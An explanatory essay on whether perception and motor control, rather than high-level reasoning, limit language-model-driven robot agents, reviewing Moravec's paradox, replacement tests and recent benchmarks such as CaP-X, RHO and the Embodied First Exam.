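# Motor control and perception as the limiting factor for robot agents

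## The claim and the parts of a robot agent

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a robot body, physical or simulated. Engineers now often build such agents around a large language model, which reads an instruction in ordinary words and works out the steps, while other software turns each step into motion. Although models of the same kind write software and prove theorems, robots that run on them still miss objects when grasping, drop them or put them down in the wrong place.

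A common claim is that perception and low-level control, rather than high-level reasoning, now limit what an AI agent can do with a body. High-level reasoning means working out what an instruction requires, which steps achieve it and in what order. Perception means estimating from sensor readings which objects are present, where they are, how they are oriented and what they touch. Low-level control means turning a chosen step into joint movements and forces, and correcting them during the step.

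### From instruction to movement

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the tomato in the fridge. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large set of simulated robot tasks, splits this job into three changes in the world: the fridge opens, the tomato ends up inside, and the fridge closes again. To bring about these changes, the robot has to succeed at six kinds of work.

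Understanding comes first, turning the instruction, usually with a camera image, into a goal. The goal specifies which tomato, which fridge, and what counts as finished (including a closed door, even though that isn't in the instruction). Understanding runs about once per instruction. Planning then turns the goal and a description of the scene into an ordered list of steps. For example, a one-armed robot should open the door before it picks up the tomato. Planning runs again whenever a step ends or something goes wrong, typically every few seconds or minutes.

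Perception turns camera images, depth readings, joint angles and sometimes touch into estimates, such as where the tomato and the handle are and how far the door has swung. Cameras commonly supply tens of images a second, and the estimates must be updated constantly because the arm and the door move, and the hand hides the tomato just as the fingers close on it.

The choice of movement uses the current step and those estimates to produce targets for the hand and joints, such as the direction of approach and the distance between the fingers. Some robots compute a path with geometry. Others use a policy, which is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps observations to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy trained on robot data that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements, so one network handles both perception and the choice of movement. Motor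 control then compares the targets with the measured state of the joints and sends commands to the motors, hundreds of times a second or more. Finally, checking compares new observations with the intended result and outputs a decision to continue, try again or make a new plan.

The humanoid-robot company Figure has published rates for a working system of this kind. In Figure's *Helix*, announced in 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a single vector of numbers to a much smaller policy, which issues movement targets 200 times a second. The policy also estimates how much of the task is complete, which provides a form of checking at the same rate. The successor system, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a third network below the policy to handle balance and contact 1,000 times a second.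 If the vision-language model still updates about 8 times a second, the policy issues about 25 targets and the third network about 125 motor commands between updates. A tomato that starts to slip can hit the floor before the vision-language model updates, so the faster networks have to catch it.

An error in one part can also cause a failure in another. In *Robots That Rove*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1984) imagined a robot told to go down the hall to the third door, go in and bring back a cup. The program is sound, but the door recogniser misses the second door because garish posters cover it and the light is poor. The count is now short by one, so the robot turns in at the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell. A separate process that continuously checks for drops in the floor takes over the controls and keeps the robot from falling.

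### Moravec's paradox

The general claim is named after Moravec because of a passage in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the idea, reprints the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology.

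In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled seeing laboratories at MIT and Stanford connect cameras and arms to computers in the early 1970s. The computers' reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot of that era, needed about five hours to cross a room, computing for 15 minutes before each metre.

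Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. A machine therefore has to meet a much higher standard to move as well as a person than to reason as well as one.

This is a plausible account of people but weak evidence about machines. The age of a skill helps explain how good humans are at it, but it is only loosely related to how much work an engineer needs to match them, since the engineer can use a different method from the brain's. Vision is a very old skill, and for a long time it fitted the paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining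 the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition, though vision's evolutionary age had not changed. Narayanan points out that people then stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox.

Narayanan also objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, don't interest them, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices, get little discussion because progress is so slight. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. Erdil makes a more cautious claim than the slogan, that the two are weakly correlated at best.

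Moravec's forecasts also test his account, because he thought computing power was what robots lacked. In 1984 he estimated that vision programs ran 100,000 times slower than vertebrate vision, and he expected "fair motor and perceptual competence in less than a decade". In *The Universal Robot* he predicted that the first generation of general-purpose robots would need a billion operations per second, arrive in 2000–2010, and do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Ordinary computers reached that speed roughly on schedule, but the robots did not appear, so something besides raw speed was missing.

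One possible explanation for the paradox is a shortage of recorded experience, proposed in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot policies. People write down mathematics and code, but they don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, and they couldn't put the skill into words. The company fine-tuned its robot-trained model on everyday jobs such as using a key and turning a sock inside out, and the model reached an average success rate of 52%. A standard vision-language model, fine-tuned without the earlier robot training, completed none of them. The company is reporting on its own model, but how long ago humans evolved these skills doesn't easily explain the difference between the two results. If a shortage of recordings is the cause, the difficulty could be temporary, because more recordings can be made.

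### The binding constraint

To find which part limits a particular robot today, engineers can look for the binding constraint, which is the part whose improvement would raise overall success most if the other parts stayed the same. This history doesn't settle which part that is.

A robot might plan a step correctly 99% of the time, perceive the scene well enough 90% of the time and execute the movement properly 80% of the time. If any one failure ruins the step and the failures are independent, the step succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71%. A task of five such steps in a row succeeds with probability 0.71⁵, or about 18%.

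| Part made perfect | One step succeeds | Five steps in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 18% |
| Planning | 72% | 19% |
| Perception | 79% | 31% |
| Execution | 89% | 56% |

Execution limits success the most here. A flawless planner would raise the success rate by only about one percentage point, whether the task has one step or five. The gains from other improvements grow with the number of steps, and perfect execution would add 18 points for a single step and 38 for five. To finish nine out of ten five-step tasks, a robot needs about 98% success on every step.

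An experiment gave a result similar to this arithmetic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, trained a VLA that succeeded on 80% of single tasks in a simulated kitchen. When a planner combined such skills into tasks of 2 to 15 steps that required moving between work areas, the robot succeeded in 19 of 100 episodes. The researchers traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. They attributed 21.0% to planning, 25.9% to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1% to manipulation.

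By that count, perfect planning could have rescued at most 17 of the 100 episodes, which seems to favour the claim. But success rose to 47% when the team left the trained policy unchanged and added task outlines drawn from demonstration videos, a visual memory of the episode, a check on whether the base stood within reach of the target, and small corrections to the hand's position. On two tasks with a real robot, it rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20. Some of these additions are themselves perception and movement, so the result does not show that planning caused the failures. Still, much of the shortfall evidently lay outside the movement policy, for example in the base stopping slightly too far from the counter.

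### The replacement test

When an episode ends because of a bad plan, counting failures can't show whether the grasp would have failed too. A more direct method is to replace one part with a perfect version, leave everything else unchanged and measure the gain. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the exact state (the true position and orientation of every object) and can give it to the agent in place of the agent's own estimates. A simulator can also carry out a command such as "pick up the cup" without a simulated hand having to grasp it.

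*PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of household chores that a simulated robot shares with a simulated human, measures how much success improves when individual parts of the system are replaced with better ones. With a language model as planner, learned movement skills and a map of the house built from camera images, the pair completed 30% of tasks. Replacing the camera-built map with exact information raised that to 57%, and also making the movement skills perfect raised it to 73%. In a separate comparison, with perfect skills, every object's location known and one planner directing both partners, a hand-written expert planner reached 84% and the language model 74%. Better perception therefore added 27 percentage points, better movement 16 and better planning about 10. The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old, and a current model would presumably come closer to the expert planner.

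The method is older than these robots. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied it to a program that captioned photographs in three stages. The first stage detected objects and activities, the second composed candidate sentences, and the third ranked them. Paid online workers corrected each stage's output by hand before it went on to the next. The share of satisfactory captions started at 57.8%. Correcting the detector's word list raised it to 68.0%, correcting the sentences to 59.3%, correcting the ranking to 73.6%, and correcting all three to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranking helped more, which is a fair reason to distrust intuition about which part of a robot is at fault.

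The test has two weaknesses, and the first is that parts interact. In one of the captioning examples, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the error, the caption got worse, because the sentence-writing stage rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a person instead. The parts of a robot interact in the same way. In *PARTNR*, the 16-point gain from perfect skills was measured on a robot that already had exact information, and no run paired perfect skills with the camera-built map. The language model in that experiment was also bad at recovering from a failed pick-up, so the same clumsy skills would have done less harm with a planner that coped better. In Moravec's corridor, one can blame the door recogniser, or a plan that relied on counting doors when the robot might have read the room numbers.

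The second weakness is that improving one part can make another the limiting factor. Suppose the robot in the table can notice a failed grasp and try once more, and a failed first try does no harm. Execution then rises from 80% to 96%, and perception, still at 90%, becomes the limiting factor. The result of a replacement test therefore applies only to one system, on one set of tasks, at one date.

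### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Moravec's paradox may mean that movement is harder to engineer than reasoning, that movement limits today's agents, or that it will still limit future ones. Each claim needs different evidence.

A part can be the limiting factor without being hard to fix. Physical Intelligence's robot had a gripper too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, so the company did not attempt to have it turn the shirt right side out. The gripper was the only limit on that task, and the company's remedy was a narrower gripper in the next hardware revision.

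Replacement tests can address whether movement limits agents now. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake offered an informal one in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). When a person controls today's hardware by teleoperation (remote control through the robot's own sensors and motors), he said, "it's incredibly capable". That is good evidence that motors and joints are not the main obstacle. But it cannot separate planning from movement, because the operator understands the task, plans it, interprets the camera images and chooses every motion.

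The third claim is a forecast, and it does not follow from the other two. Moravec held the first claim but expected the gap to close within decades. Physical Intelligence stresses how hard physical skill is for present machines, but predicts that as low-level skills become reliable, "the bottleneck will shift upward" towards the kind of training that teaches a robot what to do next. Computer vision also had a reputation for being hard until about 2012, and Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that robotics will improve slowly because it has been hard so far.

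## What a robot's programming interface hides

Engineers usually give a language model a list of ready-made commands, called primitives, rather than direct control of a robot's motors. The model writes programs that call these primitives. A language model that writes, runs and revises programs to operate a robot is called a coding agent. The primitives determine how much of the physical work the model has to do and how much it can leave to prewritten software, so the same model on the same arm can look competent or hopeless depending on which primitives it has.

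### Inside "grasp the cup"

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on simulated robot arms with two sets of primitives. With the high-level set, a program can pick up a red cube in four or five calls. One call returns a position and orientation for the hand, another brings the hand there from 10 centimetres away, a third closes the fingers, and a fourth lifts the cube. With the low-level set, the program must itself do most of what the first two calls did.

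| Job | What the low-level primitives provide | What the program has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cube in the image (segmentation) | A vision model that returns scored outlines for a phrase such as "red cube" | Pick an outline, and try other wording if none comes back |
| Locate it in space (pose estimation) | A depth image and the camera's position | Convert pixels to points in the room, drop bad readings, work out the centre and size |
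| Choose a grasp | A neural network that proposes scored hand poses | Convert the poses to the robot's coordinates and reject awkward ones |
| Reach it (inverse kinematics) | A solver that finds joint angles for a given hand pose | Choose the points the hand passes through, in order |
| Avoid collisions | Nothing in the basic set | Keep the path clear of other objects |
| Confirm the grasp | Nothing: the command that closes the fingers returns no result | Look again and test whether the cube has risen |

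Some of this is school geometry, but a program has to get all of it right. Take a pixel in column *u* and row *v* of the image, where the depth camera reads a distance *z*. Its position relative to the camera is

x = (u − cₓ) · z / fₓ  and  y = (v − c_y) · z / f_y,

where cₓ and c_y mark the centre of the image and fₓ and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels. If the centre is at column 320 and the focal length is 600, a pixel in column 440 at a depth of 0.8 metres lies 0.16 metres to the side of the camera's axis. The program must then multiply the point by a matrix that describes where the camera is and which way it faces. If it skips that step, the code still runs without an error message, and the arm reaches for the wrong place.

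High-level primitives can fail just as silently. In one trial that Fu and colleagues describe, the command for choosing a grasp returned a point beside the robot's own base, about 65 centimetres from the cube. The agent found the mistake only because its program had printed both positions. Its next program rejected any grasp within 20 centimetres of the base.

### From a menu of skills to whole programs

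The first well-known systems of this type gave the language model very little physical work. In 2022, Google's SayCan gave the model a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge, that engineers had trained on a wheeled robot with one arm. SayCan scored each skill by multiplying the language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step by a trained estimate of the chance that it would succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, and SayCan then scored the skills again.

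On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. If every completed task had a correct plan, planning failed in 16% of attempts and execution failed in another 10%. Planning was the bigger problem, although SayCan used a 2022 language model and skills that engineers had prepared for the job.

Code as Policies, by Liang, Huang and colleagues (2023), replaced the menu with Python programs. A program can repeat a step, compare two positions or compute a point slightly to the left of the bowl, none of which a menu allows. But Fu and colleagues point out that the early systems still relied on primitives that people had tuned for particular tasks, including one that stacks a list of objects in order. If a robot builds a tower by calling that primitive, its success is only weak evidence of what the language model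 can do.

In *EMBODIEDBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on both high-level commands and low-level control. In two sets of household tasks, the models called commands such as "pick up" or "open", and the simulator carried them out. In a navigation set, they moved and turned a robot by small fixed amounts. In a manipulation set, they controlled an arm with seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

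| Task set | Best model's success | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFRED) | 64.0% | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Household tasks (Habitat) | 68.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| Manipulation | 28.9% | 28.9% | 16.2% |

Taking the camera away made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores on household tasks, because the commands handled perception as well as movement. A high score on such tasks is therefore no evidence that a model can see well enough to control a robot. In the manipulation tasks, the models also received boxes drawn around the objects and estimates of the objects' positions. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes from the basic manipulation tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

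The comparison has weaknesses. The models did different tasks at the two levels, so the interface may not account for the whole gap. Yang and colleagues classed 44% of a sample of GPT-4o's manipulation failures as planning errors and 33% as perception errors, but the planning errors were mostly wrong hand poses, which most roboticists would call a movement problem. The models are also old; the two leaders, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

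Newer models narrow the gap, at least when they are given the objects' coordinates. *ST-BiBench* (Wu, Liang et al., 2026) tested models on controlling two robot arms. On 14 tasks, the models called seven ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place". On five others, they wrote out 16 numbers at a time, giving a full pose and a gripper setting for each arm, and the prompt included exact object positions. GPT-5 scored 67.0% with the commands and 66.8% with the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70.2% to 60.2%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B from 54.2% to 25.2%. GPT-5's results suggest that a strong model can choose sensible hand positions once it knows where everything is, but the tasks again differed, so the scores don't prove that the two levels are equally hard for it.

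### Taking the ready-made commands away

*CaP-X* is a better test of the interface because it keeps the tasks the same and changes the commands. Fu and colleagues ran 12 language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks. Five were lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill and fitting a peg. The other two used a pair of arms to lift an object together and to hand one over. Each task had 100 trials in each of eight tiers. In the single-turn tiers (S1 to S4), the model wrote only one program. In the multi-turn tiers (M1 to M4), it could read what had happened and write another, but the simulator did not reset between programs, so a cube that the arm had knocked over stayed there.

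| Tier | Primitives | Knowledge of the scene | Feedback between programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact state from the simulator | None |
| S2 | High-level | Estimates from camera and depth images | None |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimates | None |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Estimates | None |
| M1 | High-level | Estimates | Printed output and error messages |
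| M2 | High-level | Estimates | The same, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | High-level | Estimates | The same as M1, plus a written account of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Estimates | The same as M3 |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Some of that fall came from programs that crashed, which were more common with low-level primitives, but other programs ran to the end without completing the task.

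S1 and S2 differ only in where the program gets its knowledge of the scene, so comparing them is a replacement test for perception, like the one *PARTNR* ran on household chores. Success was lower with camera estimates. Fu and colleagues later trained a small model by trial and error in S1, because in S2 perception errors could make a correct program fail, and the training would then discourage good code.

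The S1–S2 gap misses some of the perception problem, though. In S3 and S4 the program itself converts pixels to positions, so a coding mistake there produces a perception error. The S3–S4 gap is easier to interpret because the robot, cameras and commands are identical, and S4 only removes the usage examples from the documentation. Nearly every model did worse without the examples, and neither control nor perception hardware can be the reason.

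Seven of the *CaP-X* researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote their own programs with the same primitives. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average, and no model equalled that with a single program in S4. The researchers spent a few hours testing and fixing their programs for the simple cube tasks, and two to three weeks each on fitting the peg and handing over an object. So 88.5% is roughly what the primitives allow when a skilled person has time to learn how they behave.

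Printed output and error messages (M1) also helped most models. Adding the camera image (M2) made results worse than text alone. Success was higher than in either case when a separate vision-language model compared the images before and after each program and described what had changed (M3). Fu and colleagues suspect that models struggle to combine code with pictures of physical work because they have seldom trained on the two together. The description also included a judgement on whether the task was finished, so it added some reasoning as well as changing the format.

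### What retries and practice recover

*CaP-X* also provides the strongest evidence against its own pessimistic result. With Gemini 3 Pro, low-level primitives plus feedback (M4) clearly beat high-level primitives without it (S2), and could match high-level primitives with the same feedback (M3). The researchers then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that used only low-level primitives and had three kinds of help. It received the written descriptions of change. It had a library of nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro had extracted from successful programs by all 12 models; one converts image points to room coordinates, and another selects grasps that come straight down. At each turn, it also collected nine draft programs and merged them into one.

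CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on 4 of the 7 tasks. The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because the human programs ran once without revision, while the agent could look at a failed grasp and try again. In another simulator, where a wheeled humanoid had to find and pick up a radio, the human program succeeded in 36% of 25 trials and CaP-Agent0 in 56%. The human program often drove so close that the radio dropped out of view, whereas the agent backed off to get a better look.

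Revising in this way can take up to 66 language-model calls in a trial, according to *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, June 2026). Their system does the revising in advance. A coding agent edits a folder of program files, runs them in the simulator, reads the errors and edits again. The search uses 10 of the 100 trials for each task as practice and keeps each version that does best on at least one of them. After 200 rounds, which cost about $2,800 in model fees, the best version runs alone, with no language model to rewrite it.

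| Task | CaP-Agent0, with retries (successes in 100) | RHO, one program (successes in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97 | 98 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Restack cubes | 89 | 54 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 | 53 |
| Hand over between arms | 20 | 86 |
| Fit the peg | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 68.3 | 70.0 |

Without its retries and descriptions, CaP-Agent0 drops to 24%. A single long session by one coding agent scores about the same. Elmaaroufi and colleagues let several models practise for as many turns as they liked, then froze the resulting programs, which scored between 13% and 30%. The agents tended to submit too early. RHO's 70.0% therefore depends heavily on persistence and on a simulator that the search could reset hundreds of times, which would be much harder to do with a real kitchen.

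### Control or programming?

When success falls from S2 to S4, the model has failed at programming, not the robot at control. Fu and colleagues built the high-level primitives out of the low-level ones, so both use the same arm, grasp network and joint solver. The difference lies in how well the program combines them. RHO's results on the handover support this reading, since success rose from 20 to 86 in 100 with no new sensor, motor or command.

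*CaP-X* provides another example with Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters that it trained by trial and error in a simulator. Before this training, the model often wrote programs that moved the hand to the destination and opened it without having picked anything up. Leaving out that step is a planning failure. On a real arm, the model stacked one cube on another in 3 of 25 attempts before the training and 19 after it, compared with 21 for the human-written program.

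But the better programs do much more than put steps in order. RHO's best program measures how far a held object sits from the centre of the hand and corrects for it when placing the object. Before accepting a grasp, it checks that the arm can reach both the grasp and the lifted position. It also rejects detections whose size is physically implausible. An experienced roboticist would call this knowledge of perception and movement. The coding agent acquired it by reasoning about failed trials and wrote it down as code, so better reasoning improved parts of the system that people normally describe as the robot's physical weakness. This makes it hard to credit the gain to either planning or control alone.

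Some failures do come from the tools. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of tabletop tasks with rearranged objects or altered instructions, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in only about 18% of trials. When it queried the vision model for the can of alphabet soup, it often got the outline of the tomato sauce. Many of the proposed grasps came in at an angle, and because nothing checked for collisions, the arm knocked over neighbouring objects. Even so, Elmaaroufi and colleagues reached 45.0% with the same primitives, so 18% was not the most the tools allowed.

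The peg is the hardest case. The two automated systems together fitted it once in 200 trials. The low-level commands can do the job at least some of the time, if the human average of 88.5% covers all seven tasks. Even with perfect scores on the other six, that average requires the human programs to have fitted the peg in about a fifth of trials. A person with two or three weeks could evidently use those commands more effectively than the agents could. The person presumably learned something about contact, and Fu and colleagues describe code as brittle for jobs such as insertion and pouring, which need continuous correction.

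*CaP-X* is also limited as a test of control because even its lowest tier is fairly high-level. A program specifies a set of joint angles, and the command that moves the arm doesn't return until the movement is over. Another controller carries out the movement. No tier requires the model to set the force in a motor or correct a movement while it is under way.

### From the motors upward

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 12 models at several levels of control over simulated bodies, including a pendulum, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm. At the lowest level, a model set the force in each motor. Above that, it could write a Python controller that ran without it, or design the training for a neural network that would control the body. At the highest level, it gave directions to a policy that someone else had already trained.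 For the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while a model chose each motor command, so slow replies did not count against it.

The level of control made a large difference with the four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced by setting the motors directly but could not make it stand up. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 were far worse at direct control, but the Python controllers they wrote kept the robot balanced for close to two seconds, about as long as the leading Claude models managed. The simulator waited for the models, so slow responses can't explain their poor direct control. They were better at writing a rule for balancing than at applying one themselves by setting numbers for a dozen joints. No model ever got the humanoid, which has 29 joints, to stand up from a collapsed position.

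Given a trained walking policy, the models only had to choose the four-legged robot's speed and turning direction. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks such as searching a room and finding a way through a maze. The policy handled walking, but the models had trouble keeping track of the robot's position. In one task without a camera, the model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out every movement in advance. Mythos Preview did this well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial after 20 practice runs. The models didn't have to interpret camera images or coordinate the legs, so the failure was in spatial planning, specifically in turning a map into a long list of distances and turns.

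The models made similar mistakes with a physical Go2, the type of robot used in Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch. Every model failed to walk it once around a loop of office corridors. Some passed the opening where they should have turned, and others wrongly judged that they had already turned. On another walk, Opus 4.6 walked the robot into a small bin that it had detected but judged to be safely off to the left.

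For the arm, Berman and colleagues used 40 kitchen-like tasks from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, each with five starting arrangements. The models received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but not the objects' coordinates, and replied with small movements of the hand. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. The best model, again Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones, but usually failed before finishing the task. By contrast, GPT-5 scored 66.8% in *ST-BiBench*, which supplied coordinates, though the tasks and models differ.

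Success rose sharply when the language models supervised MolmoAct, a trained VLA. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or substitute its own. But every language model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overruled MolmoAct when MolmoAct was right. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share, although 36 trials per model is a small sample. Supervision seems to help most on tasks the trained policy can't handle, and to reduce success on tasks it already knows.

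The Anthropic study also qualifies the finding in *CaP-X* that images hurt. Berman and colleagues replaced the arm's camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models improved, consistent with the earlier result, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got slightly worse, which means they were using something in the images that the descriptions left out. The set-ups differ, since *CaP-X* added images to the text that a programmer reads, while the Anthropic test replaced images with text. Even so, the trouble with images looks like a weakness of particular models, and it appears to be fading.

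The researchers then looked for what would help the models most. A larger reasoning budget made no major difference to any Claude model on the arm. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects also did little, although both contain the kind of spatial information the models lacked. A small red cursor in the view from the gripper's camera helped more. The model could move it over the image to look up which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50) to 32% (16 of 50). For the walking robot, the most reliable aid was a compass reading that gave the robot's heading in degrees. It improved every configuration the researchers tried.

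## What exact information and retries are worth

A compass or a cursor that shows distances gives a model one exact number. A simulator can give it all such numbers and also let it undo a mistake. Wang and colleagues measured how much each of these advantages helps a coding agent in the *Embodied First Exam* of November 2026.

The exam contains 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, from single arms and dexterous hands to humanoids. The team adapted 745 of the tasks from existing benchmarks and built the other 411, which include untying knots, turning the pages of a book and catching a thrown ball. It then ran eight agents on a core of 456 hard tasks. The core excludes tasks that the team judged easy or that a screening model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved, so success rates are lower than they would be on the whole exam.

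Each agent was a language model in a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. It had one attempt per test, with a time limit of 30 minutes to four hours. In *CaP-X*, Fu and colleagues tested agents that called ready-made primitives. An agent in the exam usually sends targets for the joints or the hand instead, and has to work out the rest. It may choose each movement itself, write a program that does so, or train a policy.

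### Two sets of rules

In the Privileged setting, the agent has direct access to the simulator, so it can read the exact state and reset the scene as often as it likes. For most tasks, it submits a recording of low-level commands, which a separate program replays in a fresh copy of the scene. Only the commands count, so the agent gains nothing by editing an object's position in its own copy.

In the Standard setting, the agent interacts with the simulator only through messages. It receives joint readings and calibrated colour and depth images, but never the objects' positions. It sends a short sequence of movements, and the simulation waits while the agent decides on the next sequence. In a Realtime variant, which is harder still, the simulation doesn't wait. The agent gets no resets unless the task allows some, as the tasks in nine suites do.

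A task has the same starting scene, success rule and time limit in both settings.

| Model | Privileged (391 tests) | Standard (456 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% | 24% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 38% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 9% | 4% |

On the 391 tasks that have both kinds of test, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with full access to the simulator (the Privileged setting) and 30% using the robot's sensors (the Standard setting). It solved 191 tasks only in the Privileged setting and 4 only in the Standard setting. Gemini 4 Argon's smaller drop is partly an artefact of 134 Privileged tests in which it never submitted an answer, often because its provider's content filter had stopped the session.

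Comparing simulator scores therefore requires checking how each was obtained. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran an unmodified Claude coding agent on three standard benchmarks and gave it access to the simulator's state. Their results belong closer to the left-hand column of the table than the right.

### One advantage at a time

The two settings differ in several ways, so the team also ran GPT-6 Astra under Standard rules with one or two advantages added. The first was a query that returns each object's position, orientation, size and velocity, but not the goal region or whether the task is complete. The second was practically unlimited resets, plus commands to save and restore the simulation's state.

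| Rules | Success on the 391 tasks |
|---|---|
| Standard | 28% |
| Standard with exact state | 45% |
| Standard with resets and saved states | 53% |
| Standard with both | 68% |
| Privileged | 77% |

The baseline is 28% rather than 30% because 50 of these tests used the Realtime variant. Exact state alone added 17 percentage points, and resets alone added 25. Exact state still added 15 points on top of resets, and resets added 23 on top of exact state, so the two seem to make up for largely different shortcomings.

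Scores are another 9 points higher in the Privileged setting than in the run with both advantages. In the Privileged setting, the agent can also advance the physics one step at a time, call planning tools that come with the simulator, and read the simulator's code. In one Privileged painting task, GPT-6 Astra read how the simulated brush lays down ink, wrote its own program to reproduce the brush, and used it to fit three strokes, finishing in four minutes.

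*RoboARC* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 15 physical puzzles, chosen because GPT-6 Astra had solved all of them with full access. Given the objects' exact positions and shapes and the simulator's internal readings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 32 of 45 trials. With resets as well, it succeeded in 42 of 45. Kimi 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing from the same help, succeeding in none of 45 trials under ordinary rules, 1 of 15 with the information, and none of 15 with resets added. A weaker model apparently can't use either advantage to solve the puzzles, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra's gains depend on the model as well as the tasks.

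### Precise and coarse stages

Wang and colleagues split 427 of the core tasks into stages, which are the changes in the world that complete a task. They called a type of stage precise if it needs a tight fit, a particular pose or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage only requires the robot to reach a region, fill a container, get a grasp, or open or close something. A stage's failure rate is the share of attempts reaching it that fail there.

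| Type of stage | Failure rate, Privileged | Failure rate, Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble (precise) | 34% | 80% |
| Insert (precise) | 25% | 62% |
| Catch (precise) | 18% | 57% |
| Put in a container (coarse) | 28% | 48% |
| Place (coarse) | 23% | 35% |
| Close (coarse) | 5% | 9% |

Across all eight agents, precise and coarse stages each failed 22% of the time in the Privileged setting, which gave agents exact locations and let them retry. In the Standard setting, precise stages failed 56% of the time and coarse stages 38%.

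However, that comparison mixes different suites and attempts, and an agent that reaches a late stage under Standard rules has already passed the earlier ones. Among cases where the same agent reached the same stage of the same task in both settings, the failure rate rose by 25 points at precise stages and 15 at coarse ones. The gap between precise and coarse stages is therefore still present, but smaller than in the first comparison.

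Fitting the front guard onto a fan with a dexterous hand is a typical precise stage. With full access, Claude Opus 5.5 seated the guard 20 seconds into the replay. Working through the sensors, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, when the guard must be within 5 degrees to seat, and then pushed until the whole fan moved. GPT-6 Astra did better and seated the guard twice, but each time the guard came off as the hand withdrew its fingers.

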